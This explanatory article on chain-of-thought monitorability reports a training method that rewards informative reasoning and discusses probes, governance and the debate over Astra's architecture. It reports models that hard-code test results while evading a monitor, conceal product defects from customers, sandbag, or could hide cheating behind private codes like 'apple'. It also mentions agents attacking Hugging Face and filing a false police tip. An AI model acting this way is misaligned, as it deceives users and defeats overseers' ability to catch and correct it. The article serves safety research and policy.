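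Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task, and in one it writes that it will hard-code the test results. The hard-coded program has a probability of 0.8 after that chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the term in square brackets is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.16. If the reasoning had given no hint of the plan, the program might have been equally likely after all four, and the reward would have been 0. Real programs have far smaller probabilities, but the term depends only on the ratio.

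The researchers add two refinements. First, they cap the rewards within each group, so that attempts that are already informative gain nothing from becoming more informative, and training concentrates on the least informative ones. Second, they limit how far the output that follows a given chain of thought can depart from what the original model would have produced. Without this limit, the model could earn the reward with a private code, such as writing "apple" whenever it was about to cheat, which would predict the output perfectly but be meaningless to a reader.

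The method needs no labeled examples of misbehavior, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. It also gives the model no particular monitor to evade, although it trains the reasoning directly.

### What the training recovered

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. The first was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B after training that shortened its reasoning. A judge rated its chains of thought from 0 to 4 for whether they contained the necessary reasoning and whether a person could follow them. On hard science questions, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

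The second model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, had learned to pass the visible tests on coding tasks while evading a monitor. The third, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, acted as a customer service agent. It had trained on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor that might get it shut down. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model's reasoning still became harder to monitor.

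| Measure | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheats that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false alarms on other attempts | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service: denials of a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In 1,000 coding attempts, the number of undetected cheats would fall from about 851 to 167. Most of that drop comes from less cheating, since 262 would still have gone undetected at the old detection rate. The researchers call this replacement, meaning that the model changes both its reasoning and its behavior. The alternative is revelation, where the model behaves the same way but says so, and the reward doesn't favor either one.

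Both results are useful, but neither model fully recovered. The customer service model had denied defects in under 1% of cases before anyone trained it to conceal them, and the coding monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

When the researchers rewarded length instead, the chains of thought were about as long, but the coding monitor caught only 3.9% of cheats, so longer text alone doesn't explain the coding result. On the compressed model, however, rewarding length was competitive with the new method. The researchers also checked whether the models had just learned to copy their answers into their reasoning. Removing the copied answers hardly changed the scores.

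The method has a more basic limit. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract the information. The reward also concerns only the output. A chain of thought could predict a diagnosis perfectly without revealing that the patient's sex had influenced it, the kind of omission Bürger and colleagues found.

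The formula also gives no reward for candor when the output is equally likely after any of the chains of thought. That may happen more often as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. The researchers say further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Applying the method to agents that take many steps would also take a lot of computation, because the model has to score each output against several alternative chains of thought.

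OpenAI is looking into training schemes that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment, according to Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. It is too early to say whether this method would work on a model like Astra, because the largest model in the study is an open-weight model that is much less able than Astra to reason without writing.

### Actions, probes and translations

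The most mature substitute for reading a model's reasoning is monitoring its actions. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to actions caught every attack by Astra on a planted target. These monitors are much weaker when actions reveal little, such as when a model is sandbagging or suspects it is being tested. Developers can partly make up for this by comparing results across many tests, since failure on a task the model should find easy suggests sandbagging. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, reading the reasoning still worked better overall than reading actions alone.

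Action monitoring, a possible substitute for reading a model's reasoning, also partly depends on that reasoning being readable. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that an agent able to reason unobserved could carefully plan actions that look innocent. An agent that has to plan in readable text runs a greater risk of being caught. Action monitoring would therefore probably become less reliable if models could do long planning in vectors rather than text.

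On narrow questions, probes can outperform a monitor that reads text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* compares the two directly on a small DeepSeek model. The researchers cut off the model's chains of thought at various points, and the monitors had to predict whether the response that followed would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing scores 50%.

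| Test | Text monitor, before and after training | Probe, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8%, 74.6% | 71.4%, 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1%, 73.4% | 74.1%, 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5%, 69.8% | 68.5%, 73.6% |

The probe did better every time, which fits what Ferreira and colleagues found in models that reason in vectors. But after the training, it was still wrong in about 20% to 26% of cases on this measure. A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect, while a language model can check the same text for something else if someone changes the prompt.

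The new training improved both kinds of monitor, so developers may not have to choose between readable text and better probes. Pachocki sees great value in combining the two by training monitors with direct access to the network's internals.

A third approach is to translate internal states into language. A natural language autoencoder, for example, learns to describe an activation in words that contain enough information to rebuild it. In principle, this could reveal motives nobody thought to look for, as the reasoning of the Hugging Face attackers did. But training rewards the words for carrying information about the activation, and they could drift from their ordinary sense, so the description may not mean what it appears to mean. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues don't count text from a strongly optimized autoencoder as readable when they calculate depth.

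Translation is therefore the least proven of the three. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) said that interpretability methods might eventually match or exceed reading the chain of thought but didn't yet. In December UK AISI wrote more broadly that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Today, a developer that lost readable reasoning could still catch a lot of overt misbehavior and some narrow kinds of hidden misbehavior, but would find it much harder to learn why an agent acted as it did.

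### Who pays for lost oversight

A developer that adopts a less readable design gets most of the benefit but bears only part of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a design saves its developer $1 billion a year but adds $5 billion to the expected damage from misbehavior that nobody catches in time. If the developer would pay for a tenth of that damage, it gains $500 million, while society as a whole loses $4 billion. Whenever enough of the damage falls on others, the developer has an incentive to adopt a design that leaves society worse off.

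Competition strengthens the incentive, because a developer that rejects the design may lose customers to one that adopts it. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* compares the number of loops in a model to a dial that a company could easily turn up under competitive pressure. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's could be true even if the number of loops is adjustable and OpenAI has set it low for now.

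Developers have a selfish reason to keep their models monitorable, since they use them for their own research and sabotage would hurt them too. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. This self-interest should limit how much oversight a careful company gives up, but the company will still give up more than would be best for everyone, because it doesn't count most of the harm to outsiders.

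Rumors can also push companies to abandon readable reasoning. Pachocki said he spoke up about Astra's depth partly because confused reporting might lead rivals to do so. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, compared the argument over Astra to a dispute about a public company's finances in which nobody has audited accounts. Several people responded to the news by calling for a joint standard. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to take responsibility for establishing an industry-wide one, and Korbak wanted leading companies to commit never to train an unmonitorable frontier model.

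A standard for architecture would not cover the effect of better pretraining. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released perplexity figures and are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. They may see the loss of this monitoring as unavoidable, but a company that expects to lose a tool has less reason to make sacrifices to keep it.

### What binds developers now

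OpenAI makes its main promise in Astra's system card, where it says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. OpenAI doesn't say what the limit is or how it would measure it. The exception makes sense if a good substitute for monitoring appears, but OpenAI would also decide whether one has. Pachocki has also called strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of the company's research, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

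The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends four industry norms. It says developers should publish monitorability evaluations and use the scores when making decisions about algorithms, data and architecture. "All else equal", they should also avoid training the reasoning to look nice and, until interpretability can provide similar insight, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. It adds that other considerations may override several of these. If Pachocki's figure is right, even a looped Astra arguably satisfies the architecture norm, because it still has to write out long reasoning.

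European rules go further on reporting. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this request into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, and the filing requirement doesn't set a minimum level of monitorability. Reporting to the regulator also doesn't by itself give outside researchers the information.

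*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how much misbehavior monitoring detects, and how much the chain of thought adds to detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them covers all four. The paper also recommends that developers give third parties access to the reasoning itself, because outsiders otherwise have to take the indicators on trust.

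Redwood Research has a more detailed proposal, under which companies would report the approximate depth of all their models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside evaluator would verify the figures. The evaluator might not need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel might be enough. Covering prototypes is important because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it.

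Companies would also give outside experts the unredacted results of monitorability tests, ideally about every six months. Some tests would train the model to evade monitors, since a sandbagging model might otherwise hide what it could do. Finally, each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability. These steps would make it much harder for a company to reduce monitorability in secret, but it could still do so openly.

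Stopping that would take a binding limit. Pachocki wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become widely mandated "safety bars" for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on legal grounds that developers can't be allowed to make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinize, because AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. They point to the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning was the best evidence of what they knew and intended, which courts often have to determine.

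### Whether to rely on readable reasoning

The news about Astra's architecture also started an argument about whether readable reasoning deserves this much protection. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that readable reasoning was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. Achiam thought it was worth trying to preserve but opposed making it a principle, and called strategies that depend on it "definitely doomed".

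Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a tool now just because it may eventually fail, when it is useful and nothing can replace it. Achiam answered that it is also unsound to coordinate everyone around such a brittle technique. Shavit disagreed and pointed to the research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far people can rely on the technique.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability. This opinion carries some weight because Nanda works on the methods that would have to replace the chain of thought. Nanda wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but was worried about a gradual move toward models that loop through their layers many times.

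Achiam and Shavit are partly answering different questions. Achiam is right that a plan for much more capable models can't assume their reasoning will stay readable, and Astra's results support this. But this doesn't mean a developer should give up readability today for a modest gain in performance. Achiam's stronger argument is that protecting readable reasoning could lead people to depend on it too much and neglect alternatives.

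OpenAI already depends a good deal on readable reasoning. According to the system card, the main protection against harm is Astra's alignment, while monitoring provides visibility and an extra layer of defense. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that part of the evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading its chain of thought. Pachocki has written that being able to check alignment techniques is arguably even more important than the techniques themselves, and that chain-of-thought monitoring has been OpenAI's primary bet for doing so. OpenAI also calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it makes for why a system is safe. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the company loses both a layer of defense and some of its grounds for trusting the model.

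People also disagree about how soon a replacement might arrive. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon predicted in September that within a year, monitors based on interpretability would be at least as good as reading the chain of thought in every respect. Greenblatt didn't expect strong interpretability that soon. He added that the prediction could come true for a bad reason, if the chain of thought lost nearly all its value and left a weak method as the best available.

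In that case, developers could still slow down. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards.
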